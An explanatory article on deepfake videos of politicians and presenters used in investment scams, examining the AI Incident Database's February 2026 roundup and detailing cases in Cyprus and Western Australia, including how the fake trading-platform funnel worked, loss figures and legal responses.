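# Deepfake politicians and journalists in investment scams: the cases in the AI Incident Database's February 2026 analysis

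## The AI Incident Database and its February 2026 analysis

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Fraudsters use deepfakes of politicians, news presenters and business figures to advertise investments. A viewer who trusts the person shown may follow a link and send money.

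Much of what outsiders know about these scams comes from press stories and official warnings. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that gathers such documents on every kind of harm involving AI and groups them by event. Its lead editor, Daniel Atherton (2026), called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in *AI Incident Roundup*, a review of new entries published on 2 February. Four days later the Guardian reported his analysis to a much wider audience. The examples included deepfakes of the president of Cyprus, the premier of Western Australia and Swedish journalists.

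### Who runs the archive

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where investigators log accidents so that others can avoid repeating them (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2022). The Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the archive. Its executive director is Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher who launched the project, and it has a voting board of three. The Digital Safety Research Institute, a partner organisation, provides substantial support, including several of the engineers. Collection of reports began in 2018, according to the Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. By mid-November 2026, incident ID numbers had passed 1,800.

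Anyone may submit a report, but Atherton, who holds a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University, does a great deal of the work. By the archive's tally, he has contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters together and 93 from the next named person. He also edits the entries and writes the periodic roundups. So when he describes a pattern in the records, he largely found and worded those records himself. The pattern may still be real, but he is not an outside researcher finding it in somebody else's data.

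### From news story to incident ID

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors work. The current version dates from October 2026, eight months after the roundup, but keeps the basic distinctions of the earlier guide. The main one is between a report and an incident ID. A report is a single source document, usually a news story. An incident ID is the number of one event, together with the editors' short account of it, and every report about that event goes under the same number.

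Someone first submits a story with its title, author, date, web address and full text. An editor then searches the archive for the same event. If it is already there, the editor adds the story to the existing ID, even if the story reports a later lawsuit or a corrected loss figure. If the event looks new, the editor decides whether it qualifies. It must be a specific occurrence in which an AI system played a part and harm occurred or nearly occurred, and at least one source must support these essentials. To judge the AI's part, editors use a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

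Atherton and McGregor allow a scam incident to begin when someone deploys the deceptive material against a target, before any money moves. A transfer that a bank employee stops at the last moment can count as near harm. An investment deepfake can therefore have an incident ID even if nobody paid.

Once an event qualifies, the editor gives it a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and tags who built the AI system, who used it and whom it harmed. The entry on Western Australia is a typical example of how little source material an entry can have. AI Incident Database's *Report 6350* is a story from the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, about a false endorsement by the premier, Roger Cook. Atherton filed it as the only report under AI Incident Database's *Incident 1261*. He could list the technology's builders only as unknown developers of deepfake and voice-cloning tools,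 and its users only as unknown scammers.

More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, Booth (2026) reported for TIME in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Atherton explained to Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, Meta becomes part of the story because it owns both platforms, but the press coverage leaves out which tools the scammers used to make it.

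Editors also have to judge where one event stops and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the trouble they have with harms that recur in nearly the same form and with long campaigns of many smaller events. One example is "Quantum AI", a name that scammers have attached to supposed trading systems since about 2020. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, chose Incident 1236 as the central entry for that network, yet a deepfake of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest promoting "Quantum AI" has its own number, 1260. A single ID, 1256, covers a reported 5,000 investors in Sweden, which is one reason to be careful with counts of IDs.

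### Why the entries say "purported" and "reportedly"

Almost every entry that Atherton reviewed in February 2026 has a hedge in its title, though older titles in the archive can be blunt, such as "Gender Biases in Google Translate". The AIID's definition of an incident is hedged too, since it requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors hedge because they work from public documents, which often leave out which model someone used or how many people it hurt. Nobody can recover some of these facts, and better reporting cannot always settle the counterfactual question of whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

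Atherton and McGregor turn this into rules for wording. When a claim rests on a source's word, the editor writes "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly". If a court or regulator has formally found a violation, the editor may state the finding outright, but after a settlement without an admission, the wrongdoing is still described as "alleged". They also caution that a detection tool's result alone may not justify stating as fact that a contested video came from an AI system.

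A hedge in a title may cover only some of its claims. The title of Incident 1293 describes a "purported" deepfake of Cyprus's president that "reportedly" defrauded citizens, so Atherton vouches for neither the technique nor the losses. In the Swedish title he hedges only the AI origin of the advertisements and states the number of investors and the sum, 500 million kronor, as fact. "Purported" means that the editors are relying on someone else's judgement that the video was synthetic, often that of a single reporter or the official shown in it. The word does not mean that they doubt there was a scam.

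### The roundup of 2 February 2026

Atherton's review covered 108 incident IDs, numbers 1254 to 1361, which the archive added from November 2025 through January 2026. Many of the events were recent, but one dates from 2020, and a scam that reportedly cost an Ottawa couple CA$177,023 dates from October 2023. Fraud came first among five themes. The others were sexual imagery made without consent, errors and misuse by public institutions, harmful chatbot answers, and physical systems such as driverless cars.

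He called impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive thread in the batch and said this was consistent with earlier roundups. In the previous one, he had described networks that bought advertising space for deepfakes of politicians and celebrities.

He outlines a scheme with three stages. A public figure appears to endorse a product or platform. The scammers then spread the clip through social networks with a large reach. People who respond enter a funnel, the marketing term for a series of steps that narrows many viewers down to a few customers, and the last step here is a money transfer. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used in Financial Scam in Portugal* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, describes a case from the same month that fits this outline closely. The clips showed Prime Minister Luís Montenegro and CNN Portugal presenters and ran as YouTube advertisements,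 and imitation news sites led viewers to a supposed AI trading platform. The steps between the clip and the transfer can vary. South Korean scammers posed as financial experts and drew investors into chat rooms before sending them to fake share-trading apps, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Investment Fraud Scams in South Korea* (2026), also a machine-written summary of press coverage.

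These are the incidents that Atherton cited as examples of impersonation for profit:

| Whom the scammers imitated or targeted | Incident IDs |
|---|---|
| Thai news presenters and business figures | 1254, 1255 |
| Swedish investors | 1256 |
| Andrew Forrest and Roger Cook, Australia | 1260, 1261 |
| Greece's finance minister | 1271 |
| Government figures in Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus | 1288, 1289, 1290, 1293 |
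| Elon Musk, in several countries | 1276, 1306, 1317, 1325, 1328 |
| Doctors and promoters of wellness products | 1314, 1341, 1359 |

That makes 18 IDs, a sixth of the batch. Number 1317, in which a fake Musk sells a diabetes treatment, also belongs with the health cases. Atherton offered the list as examples and did not try to make it complete. Other entries in the batch would fit just as well, including one about a Turkish couple who reportedly lost 1.5 million lira after seeing a deepfake investment video.

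Atherton explained the pattern by arguing that a fake has to be plausible only until someone acts on it, so it need not survive an expert's inspection or even a second viewing. He called the result "industrialized plausibility" and gave it a rough formula, in which cheap realism, distribution and weak verification add up to the large-scale capture of other people's credibility. Generative AI accounts only for the realism. Distribution comes from the social networks' advertising and recommendation systems, for which he cited Incident 1268, on fraud revenue at Meta. His term "industrial fraud stack" refers to the whole chain, with the deepfake as its front end.

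The roundup has obvious gaps as evidence for a business model. Atherton gave no total for losses and did not compare these scams with investment fraud that doesn't use deepfakes. He also cited no incident to support his plausible claim that scammers adjust their clips according to what draws clicks. He described the same kind of scam recurring in many countries, mostly from the perspective of the victims and the people impersonated. This is good evidence that the method is widespread, but much weaker evidence of how the businesses behind it operate or whether they make more money than they did before.

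### The Guardian's article

The Guardian published Aisha Down's article "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds" on 6 February 2026. Pam (2026) reproduced its opening under the same title. Down wrote that the tools for tailored and even personalised scams had become inexpensive and easy to use at scale, and that the analysis catalogued more than a dozen recent cases.

The newspaper's account differs from the blog post in some details. It calls the roundup a "study", though the roundup is one editor's commentary on a quarter's new entries, with no sampling and no stated method of analysis. The newspaper also refers to personalised scams, which Atherton did not write about. His closest remarks concern the targeting systems of advertising platforms. The newspaper mentions Swedish journalists, but Atherton mentions only Swedish investors.

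The article also called Western Australia's premier, Roger Cook, "Robert Cook". Both the ABC's story and Atherton's list of incidents have his name right, so the mistake arose at the newspaper. *Deepfake Fraud Taking Place On an Industrial Scale, Study Finds*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, repeated the wrong name along with the rest of the passage. Other outlets also repeated the description of the analysis as a "study", including, by 9 February, the Irish site TechCentral.ie in *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026). None of this affects whether the scams took place, but several outlets repeating a claim about these cases may all be copying one outlet, and anyone who searches for the premier under the wrong name will miss the original record.

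Down also consulted researchers outside the archive's editorial staff. One was Simon Mylius, who is affiliated with the research group MIT FutureTech and had calculated that fraud was the largest category of incident in 11 of the previous 12 months. He used a tool that he and colleagues built on top of the AIID. A language model reads the news reports attached to each incident and assigns the incident to a class of risk, one of which is "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The fraud class covers much more than investment deepfakes, and the calculation ranks the incidents people report to the archive, which may not be the kinds that happen most often. Atherton later noted in the *AI Incident Roundup* of May 2026 that Down had taken up his analysis.

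Fred Heiding, who studies AI-assisted scams at Harvard, told Down that the tools have become so cheap that almost anyone can use them, and that their output has become very good.

### What it takes to make one

Scammers probably made most of the fake endorsements in these cases by taking genuine footage of the person, such as an interview or a press conference, and changing what they say.

These deepfakes rely on voice cloning and lip-synchronisation. Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice. The software has been trained on recordings of many speakers to model how voices differ, so it needs only a short sample to estimate what is distinctive about one voice. Lip-synchronisation redraws the mouth and the area around it, frame by frame, to match the new soundtrack, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The studio, suit, flag and hand gestures can all be real,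 which is a large part of why such a clip fools a viewer who is only half paying attention. In November 2026, the Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned of a fake of this type, in which someone had altered the sound and content of a real video of a surgeon so that he seemed to recommend a parasite remedy. The AI Incident Database reproduced the warning.

A deepfake needs very little source material. The makers of the Cook video reportedly used less than ten seconds of real footage and voice. Heads of government provide more than that in any public appearance, and newsreaders do so every evening, well lit and facing the camera, so the people audiences are most inclined to trust are also the easiest to copy. Quality is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for sound. By the end of 2025, voice cloning had crossed what Lyu (2025) called the "indistinguishable threshold" in *2026 will be the year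 you get fooled by a deepfake*.

After the click, some victims are led to a fake trading platform, where they pay the scammers directly and watch invented profits grow on a website or app, though nobody has invested their money. Others are drawn into a pump and dump, in which the organisers use false tips to drive up the price of real but thinly traded shares, then sell their own holdings to the people they misled.

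## Cyprus: the president in videos for a fake trading platform

Scammers used a deepfake video in which President Nikos Christodoulides of Cyprus, former Disy party leader Averof Neophytou and former finance minister Haris Georgiades seemed to promote an investment platform as a way to bring prosperity for all. About 15 people fell for it and lost money, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI-generated scam videos using Cyprus president and celebrities dupe victims* (2025), a copy of an article from the local news site in-cyprus.

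That article is the only report under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1293*, the entry Atherton cited in his roundup. It surveys the fakes that circulated in Cyprus during 2025 and covers the video of the three politicians in one sentence. The reporter did not name the platform or the social network, or date the video. Other fakes in the survey used the singer Anna Vissi, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde, and the Greek presenter Sakis Tanimanidis, who seemed to recommend an app on a Facebook page that imitated the newspaper Phileleftheros.

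The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1063*, an older entry from May 2025, has far more on how the fraud worked. It concerns videos of the same three men. Its one report, the AI Incident Database's *Investment scam uses AI videos of Cyprus politicians to defraud public* (2025), also comes from in-cyprus and summarises a broadcast interview with Marios Drousiotis, president of the Cyprus Consumers Association. The association had paid scammers the €250 they asked for to find out what they would do next.

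### Inside the fake trading platform

The article does not separate what the association learned by making a payment itself from what victims told it, but the order of events is clear. The fraud starts with lip-synced videos on social media in which politicians recommend investing as a way out of economic difficulties. The association's alert, which the Cyprus Mail reported on 8 May 2025 in *Fake investment schemes use photos of Cypriot politicians and celebrities* (2025), describes a table of expected profits that the scammers show people at this stage. Some schemes promised significant earnings within a day.

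A viewer who signs up gets a phone call soon afterwards. The caller claims to be a "financial advisor", sets up a personal account and explains how to make the first payment, which was €250 on one platform and €150 on another. Many people can afford to risk that much, and the scammers learn from the payment who is worth calling again.

Within days the account shows €500 to €600. To the victim, it looks as if they tested the platform with a small sum and doubled their money. This is probably more persuasive than the video, because even someone who distrusts politicians can trust a balance that seems to come from their own money. Drousiotis said the fraud could take in even the most suspicious people.

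The "advisor" then presses for more money. Some victims told the association that they had put in their last available funds. Two police cases from Cyprus show how long this stage can last. A 77-year-old man saw an advertisement in June 2024, registered on a platform and lost €142,000 in 27 transfers between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Cyprus-FAQ's *Elderly Cypriot Scammed Out of €142,000 in Online Investment Fraud*. A 79-year-old man sent €254,679 abroad in 15 transfers between January and March 2026, according to Kiprinform's *Police probe online investment scam that cost 79-year-old man €254,679* (2026). Neither advertisement is known to have contained a deepfake, but the calls and repeated payments match the association's description.

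The largest case in the Drousiotis interview began with €40,000, which appeared on screen to grow to €195,000. The €155,000 profit was invented, so the actual loss was €40,000.

A victim who believes the invented €195,000 is real has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the "advisor", and may think a further charge of a few thousand euros is a small price for withdrawing the rest.

Victims usually discover the fraud when they try to withdraw money. Drousiotis described excuses, then delays, then silence. Those who realised what had happened and demanded an explanation received threats, though the article gives no details of them. Other scammers respond to a withdrawal request by demanding more money. Scammers told a Nicosia pensioner that there were "problems with bank details" and that she must pay €5,000 to correct them, according to Cyprus-FAQ's *Nicosia resident loses 39 thousand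 euros to online scammers*. She grew suspicious and broke off contact. Later, two strangers posing as a lawyer and a financial regulator's employee offered to recover her money, and she sent them a further €29,000, most of her total loss.

This second fraud, which targets people who have already lost money, has continued. *Νέα απάτη με crypto* (Πογιατζή, 2026), in the newspaper Phileleftheros, reports that a 61-year-old man went to the police in Paphos in September 2026 after losing more than €77,600 in cryptocurrency, first to a fake investment and then to a fake offer to recover the money.

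Banks seldom reimburse such losses. According to central bank data summarised in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), the average fraudulent credit transfer in Cyprus was €6,300 in the second half of 2025. This was the highest in the euro area, where the average was €1,800. In 70% of cases, fraudsters had manipulated the account holder into paying. Customers have historically borne about 95% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, and most of the fraudulent payments went to accounts outside Cyprus, where money is harder to recover.

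Little of this kind of fraud depends on AI. *International coalition uncovers EUR 3 million online investment fraud*, from Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, describes a group that German investigators were already pursuing in 2022. The group took modest first payments, showed victims fake charts and had fake brokers call to press for more. A Belgian public warning, ctr-csr.be's *Beware these new fraudulent trading platforms*, lists six ways in which such platforms find their victims. Deepfakes improve one of these, advertisements that mention a celebrity. The others include dating apps, trading groups and text messages that seem to have reached the wrong person.

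### What the 15 people lost

The only loss figure for Incident 1293 comes from the in-cyprus article: "Around 15 people in Cyprus lost between €10,000 and €15,000". This could mean that each person lost that much, for a total of about €150,000 to €225,000, or that the whole group did, for an average of roughly €670 to €1,000 each.

Atherton chose the first reading and wrote that the victims "each" lost the amount. He also wrote that Cypriot authorities had reported the scam. The article quotes Giorgos Michailidis, head of the Digital Security Authority, but does not attribute the number of victims or the sum to him or anyone else.

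Other websites have interpreted the ambiguous sentence in opposite ways. Cyprus Insider's *Ai-generated scams* says the victims "collectively" lost €10,000 to €15,000, while Cyprus-FAQ's *Cases of deepfake-video fraud are increasing in Cyprus* says they lost that much "each", "according to authorities". Both pages repeat the in-cyprus article's examples and its quotations from Michailidis but add no new information about the victims, so they don't help determine what the original sentence meant.

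The first reading, that each person lost between €10,000 and €15,000, is more natural in English. It also fits the fraud better, since the callers aim to get people to pay more than the first few hundred euros. However, in-cyprus's headline mentioned only "thousands", which would understate a total above €150,000. The range is also oddly narrow for the individual losses of 15 people, since losses in comparable Cypriot cases run from a €250 deposit to a quarter of a million euros. It may be somebody's rough idea of a typical loss rather than a tally of complaints.

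Police statistics cannot confirm either version. District investigators received 921 reports of online fraud in 2025, with losses of €10,352,540, $4,185,955 and £5,272, according to Sigmalive's *Online fraud losses exceed €10.3 million in 2025*. Police listed fake investment platforms among the most common types but gave no separate totals for them or for deepfakes. The euro losses alone average about €11,200 a case, so a loss of €10,000 to €15,000 is quite ordinary for Cyprus, though the average also covers stolen card details and false invoices.

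The national total also differs slightly between reports. Sigmalive's *Online scams on the rise, losses reach millions in 2025* lists 920 cases and €10,452,540, exactly €100,000 more, with identical dollar and pound amounts. A one-digit copying error would explain the difference in euros. The higher reading of Incident 1293 is about 2% of the euros that people in Cyprus reported losing to online fraud that year, whichever total is used.

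### One campaign or two?

The archive treats the May and December reports as separate events, but they have a good deal in common.

| | Incident 1063 | Incident 1293 |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the archive | 12 May 2025, with activity since January | 6 December 2025 |
| Politicians shown | Christodoulides, Neophytou, Georgiades and, later, a minister | Christodoulides, Neophytou, Georgiades |
| Platforms | Two, asking for €250 and €150 | One, with no deposit stated |
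| People affected | 14 told the association in one day | About 15 |
| Losses | More than €40,000 in one case | €10,000–15,000, each or together |
| Source | Cyprus Consumers Association | No source for the losses |

The same three politicians appear in both schemes, which would be a strange coincidence if the schemes were unrelated. The December date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nothing in the article places the video in December and most of the fakes it describes date from between March and August. The reporter may well have been describing the videos the Consumers Association had been following since January. The number of victims is close to the 14 in Drousiotis's interview and could even be that earlier figure, rounded from memory, although the article does not mention the association.

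In its May alert, the association listed three platforms known to be deceiving consumers: SectorCapitals, EasyProfit and FortuixAgent. It said the scammers had misused images of the three politicians, the journalist Katerina Agapitou and Sir Stelios Haji-Ioannou, the founder of easyGroup. Two months earlier, social media advertisements had used a deepfake of Haji-Ioannou to promote "easyProfit", promising returns of up to 96%, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *Deepfake video of Sir Stelios Haji-Ioannou used to push crypto scam* (2025). In-cyprus included the same advertisement in its December survey. So the two reports draw partly on the same wave of scams, but nobody has published which politician's video led to which platform.

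Several groups may be using the same faces, because fraudsters can copy or buy a successful clip. The association had found at least two platforms by May. A video that worked in spring could also have returned in autumn linked to a new website, and an editor might reasonably count that as a new event.

Technical traces would be better evidence. In *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*, Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared dozens of deepfake campaigns in several languages. It judged that a single group was probably behind many of them, because they shared features of their infrastructure as well as their tactics. For Cyprus, comparing web addresses, phone numbers and receiving bank accounts might settle the matter, but the two articles contain none of these. The association promised to gather evidence and may have some.

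Anyone searching the archive could easily miss the overlap between Incidents 1063 and 1293, because neither entry has a note pointing to the other. Atherton's note on Incident 1063 points instead to Incident 1064, a fake "Bank of Cyprus Trading AI Platform" from November 2024 that used the face of the bank's chief executive. Incident 1063 lists Neophytou (spelt Neofytou) and Georgiades as harmed but leaves out the president, who is the only one of the three tagged in Incident 1293. Both entries do appear on the AI Incident Database's page for a much broader group of victims, *General public of Cyprus*.

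The two entries seem more likely to come from one continuing campaign, or from several groups sharing the same videos, than from two unconnected frauds. The February roundup did not count the case twice, because Incident 1063 was already in the archive before the period the roundup covered. But a researcher who adds up every Cypriot entry should not treat these two as independent or add their victims together.

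### Warnings, blocked websites and the platforms' silence

Cypriot authorities knew about the method well before December. On 27 March 2025, police warned that scammers were using fake photos and videos of celebrities to advertise investments on social media, Cyprus-FAQ reported. They advised people to invest only through licensed institutions or advisers. The Consumers Association issued its alert in May and asked victims to send in their details. It hoped to recover the money, or at least to stop others from paying, and said it might appeal to European Union bodies if enough people came forward. It is unknown whether the association recovered any money.

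The financial regulator, the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission (CySEC), publishes lists of websites that offer investments without a licence. Its list of 20 May 2025, which the Cyprus Mail printed in *Regulator urges investors to avoid dealings with unlicensed trading websites* (2025), had 14 addresses. None matched the three platforms the association had named 12 days earlier. Such a list can confirm that a site is suspect, but a site missing from it may still be suspect. It is safer to check whether the company has a licence, as CySEC also recommends.

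In-cyprus gave most space to Michailidis, the Digital Security Authority's commissioner. He said that no tools or mechanisms existed to protect people from malicious AI, and that even experts lacked the means to detect it. He expected criminals to ignore any EU rule requiring them to label AI content. He advised people to be observant, for instance by looking at hands and fingers, and recalled a fake photo of a rescuer with six fingers.

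That advice suits pictures generated entirely by AI. It is much less useful against a lip-synchronised video, where the hands are usually real. Michailidis's other suggestion, to call back and make sure, is sounder because it does not depend on spotting a flaw in the image. A licence check has the same advantage, and it would have worked even if the president had really made the endorsement.

His statement that no protection existed was also too sweeping. It fairly describes an ordinary viewer's position when faced with a convincing video, but the authorities can act against the website behind it. Maria Pentagiotou, of the police's cybercrime subdivision, discussed fake videos of politicians and journalists promoting investments in a radio interview. Sigmalive's report on the interview added that police work with Michailidis's own authority to block websites built to deceive the public. Since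 October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have also had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a transfer goes through. The central bank's figures for 2025 came too early to show an effect, and the check will find no mismatch if the victim has been given the account holder's real name.

No response from the social networks is known. Neither in-cyprus article quotes a platform, reports a takedown or explains whether the videos ran as paid advertisements or ordinary posts. In Incident 1063, Atherton listed "social media platforms" among the systems involved, without naming any. He also wrote that the videos had spread through messaging apps and that the authorities were investigating. The article under that entry mentions only social media, and its coverage of the police is limited to complaints from citizens and the difficulty of tracing the culprits.

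The government has publicly disowned at least one other fake, an AI-generated conversation between Christodoulides and a journalist from the state broadcaster. Its spokesman, Konstantinos Letymbiotis, did so on 27 June 2025, within hours of the video's appearance, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Video of presidential interview branded fake by spokesman* (2025). The broadcaster also issued a denial. Such denials can reach people who have seen a video in the news, but they are less likely to reach someone who saw an investment advertisement alone on a phone and is already talking to an "advisor".

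Official warnings continued through 2026. In October, CySEC stepped up a campaign against AI-generated investment fraud alongside its financial education programme in schools (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus regulator steps up campaign against digital investment fraud*, 2026). The same month, police joined an Interpol campaign about criminals who imitate relatives and colleagues (Cyprus Mail, *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated*, 2026).

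### A right to one's own face and voice

Shortly before the in-cyprus article appeared, Christos Christofidis, then an MP for the left-wing party Akel, submitted a bill to stop people from using another person's likeness in AI material without consent. He told the site that he had watched a video three times before concluding that someone had altered it with AI. It showed a well-known presenter selling a weight-loss product.

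The House commerce committee took up Christofidis's proposal on 27 January 2026. He had modelled it on a Danish proposal that gives people a distinct legal right over their face and voice, with exceptions for satire and criticism. The attorney-general's office suggested also making harmful deepfakes a crime, the Cyprus Mail reported in *Deep fake videos legislation submitted to House* (2026). Christofidis also mentioned the fake presidential interview, according to Sigmalive's *AKEL proposal*.

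Parliament passed the bill on 12 March 2026, making it a criminal offence to publish a deepfake of someone without their consent. In his speech to the House, Christofidis gave investment scams as one reason for the change, as quoted in the Cyprus Mail's *New law seeks to outlaw deepfakes* (2026).

The new rules, Law 29(I)/2026, are part of the country's copyright law. One section covers imitations of a performer's work. Another protects everyone's physical characteristics, including voice and behaviour, until 50 years after death. Anyone whose likeness appears in a deepfake without their express consent can sue for damages or ask a court to stop it. If the infringement is on a commercial scale, the court can order the disclosure of financial documents. Cyprus previously had no general right to one's own image, so people in the president's position had to rely on data protection law and the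 constitutional right to private life. All this comes from a legal analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*, which also finds that the law will mainly affect unauthorised commercial uses of a likeness.

A fake endorsement of a trading platform seems to be such a use, and no scammer could pass it off as satire. Yet the law does little for the 15 people who lost money, because the right belongs to the person imitated. Christodoulides, Neophytou or Georgiades could sue over the video, but an investor would still have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud. Either case would also require finding the culprits, and Drousiotis said that even the police's Economic Crime Unit had trouble tracing them. In Sigmalive's *Online fraud rises as Cyprus crime shifts digital*, police spokesman Vyronas Vyronos later blamed the same difficulty on the international networks behind many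 online frauds. Some investigations lead to Cyprus itself. The Maltese Police (2025) reported raids there over investment fraud, in an operation that also covered Germany and Spain.

During the final debate on the bill, independent MP Alexandra Attalidou made a similar point about enforcement and called for a stronger cybercrime unit, according to Sigmalive's *Cyprus passes deepfake legislation to protect citizens*.

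Deepfakes are easier to deal with when their makers can be reached, as a dispute from September 2026 shows. The actor Giorgos Zenios announced legal action over AI videos in which his comic character slapped political figures, and the creators apologised and offered to remove them. OECD's *Cypriot Actor Outraged by AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Pursues Legal Action* (2026), which summarises the case, does not name the law he meant to use. People who run a fake trading platform under a false name from another country do not have the same reason to apologise or remove their videos.

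In *Ποιος θα πει στους ψηφοφόρους τι είναι αληθινό το 2028;*, Πιμπίσιης (2026) reported for Phileleftheros that by November 2026 Cyprus still had no body responsible for countering deepfakes and warning the public about them during an election campaign. The article is about the 2028 presidential election, not fraud. But by then Cyprus and seven other member states had asked the European Union for closer supervision of the platforms' algorithms and for protection against impersonation.

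## Western Australia: Premier Roger Cook in a YouTube advertisement

In November 2025, a YouTube advertisement showed a deepfake of Western Australia's premier, Roger Cook, recommending an investment that supposedly paid A$19,200 in the first month on a stake of A$400. The advertisement is easier to study than the Cypriot videos because reporters named the platform and quoted the script, but nobody is known to have lost money.

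### From a viewer's tip to the premier's denial

ABC News' *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025) is the only report under Incident 1261. It describes how a member of the public reported the advertisement to Consumer Protection WA, the state's consumer watchdog, on the morning of Friday 7 November. Staff traced the "domain holder" and asked for the advertisement to be removed.

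Late that day, the watchdog published a warning that the scammers wanted personal information as well as money, Lane reports in *Roger Cook ‘very distressed’ to see himself used in AI deepfake video* (The West Australian).

On Saturday afternoon, Cook called the scam "disgusting" and said that the government does not endorse investment schemes or particular financial products. This statement is more useful to the public than a denial of one video because it also applies to future fakes. He also worried that people now have to keep asking whether what they see is real, then joked that they should be sceptical only of this video and not of him in general.

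The authorities issued a public warning less than a day after the tip. It is unknown how long the advertisement had already been running or how many people saw it. The archive dates the incident to 8 November, the day of the ABC story, although the advertisement was running by the 7th.

Lane's article is not in the archive, but it quotes the watchdog's written statement and more of Cook's remarks, so the case is better documented than it appears from the entry's single report. There is little doubt that the video was fake, since Cook knows whether he recorded it.

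### What the script promised

The fake Cook speaks to the camera from behind a dark wooden desk, in a room meant to look like his office. He starts by saying that many people have asked why nobody made this opportunity public earlier, and answers that "we took the time to make sure it's safe, transparent and genuinely effective".

A sceptical viewer might well ask the same question, since a government scheme that made people rich would have been widely reported. The script presents the lack of news as a sign of caution, as if officials had spent the time testing the product. The fake Cook seems to mean the government when he says "we", and the advertisement's label also claimed government backing, with the words "endorsed by the Government and open to everyone".

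He then says that users who put in $400 see average returns of around $19,200 in their first month, which is 48 times their investment. Money would have to grow by almost 14% a day, compounded, to do that in 30 days. Anyone who reinvested the whole balance at the same rate would have $921,600 after two months, about $44 million after three and more than $2.1 billion after four.

Few people do that calculation while waiting for a programme to resume. They see a stake that many can afford and a prize that is believable on its own, since plenty of people earn $19,200 in a few months. The script also calls the figure an average, so a viewer can expect it without feeling especially lucky. But a monthly average conflicts with the opening, because an offer that has only just become public should not yet have many users who have been using it for a full month.

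The $400 was worth roughly €225, close to the €250 that one of the platforms in Cyprus requested as a first payment. After that payment, a "financial advisor" made calls pressing for more. The Cook scheme may have worked the same way, but neither ABC News nor Lane names a trading platform or describes what happened to people who signed up.

Three months earlier, another YouTube advertisement had used a deepfake of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to ask Australians for $400. It is *Incident 1237* in the AI Incident Database, dated 4 August 2025. The Australian Financial Review's *Bizarre Albanese deepfake scam ads on YouTube promise tax ‘dividends’* (2025) describes the deepfake speaking with an American accent and promising $35 an hour, or more than $25,000 a month, from automated cryptocurrency trading. The advertisement linked to an imitation of the Canadian broadcaster CTV's website,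 which promised a lower income of "up to $3000 per month".

Its makers had probably adapted material intended for North America without checking it carefully. The Cook script suited its audience better because it used a local politician and mentioned Australians. Both advertisements asked for the same deposit and presented a private scheme as government policy. The scammers may therefore have shared a template, but these similarities are not enough to show that the same people made both advertisements.

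### Why a viewer could miss the flaws

Trish Blake, the state's Commissioner for Consumer Protection, told ABC News that the way the advertisement appeared made it more believable. She described it as a pop-up that interrupts a show the viewer is watching. Someone suspicious of a video would normally replay it, perhaps more slowly, or show it to somebody else. Blake said viewers cannot go back or slow this one down, and the fast delivery makes them feel they must get in quickly.

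She said that viewers with time to look could notice that the lips do not move in time with the words and that the hands look a bit unusual. Cook also thought that anyone watching closely could tell the advertisement was fake, but that it would look legitimate to a casual observer.

Blake cited no test of whether people miss more fakes in advertisements than in clips they can replay. Her explanation is plausible, though, and it gives some support to Atherton's argument that a fake has to convince people only until they act on it, because a mediocre deepfake can be enough if the viewer sees it only once.

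The setting may matter even more on a television, where viewers are used to commercials that a broadcaster has vetted. According to the Australian Financial Review, people had seen the Albanese advertisement on their TV sets, and YouTube accounted for 7.7% of all viewing on Australian TV screens in early 2025, compared with 9.3% for Netflix. It is unknown whether the Cook advertisement also ran on televisions.

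The odd hands may also be a clue to how the scammers made the video. Lip-synchronisation alone would not have changed real hands, so if Blake was right about them, software may have generated much more of the picture, possibly including the office. This is a guess, because nobody has published a technical analysis.

After listing the faults in this deepfake, Blake said that some others are now so good that people cannot detect them without further technology. She advised people to assume that all such advertisements are scams until proved otherwise, which works equally well when the video has no faults.

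### The ten seconds of footage

According to the AI Incident Database, the video "reportedly uses less than 10 seconds of real footage and voice", but this claim does not appear in the database's only source. Blake told the ABC that scammers can make a deepfake of anybody from ten seconds of recorded picture and sound. She did not say how much the makers of this video had used.

Atherton, the entry's only listed editor, seems to have turned her general remark into a fact about the Cook video. The archive's page about the premier has the same description, so comparing the two pages would appear to confirm the error. It is not known how much footage the video's makers used, but they had no reason to stop at ten seconds when so much footage of a premier is available.

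Blake's figure is best taken as a rule of thumb. In an older Consumer Protection WA blog post, *AI scams*, her office said scammers needed less than a minute of someone's voice and a few photos to make a deepfake. In the same post, the office withdrew its earlier advice to check an online romantic partner's identity by video call and recommended meeting in person instead, since scammers can now manipulate video calls too.

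### Removal requests and Google's silence

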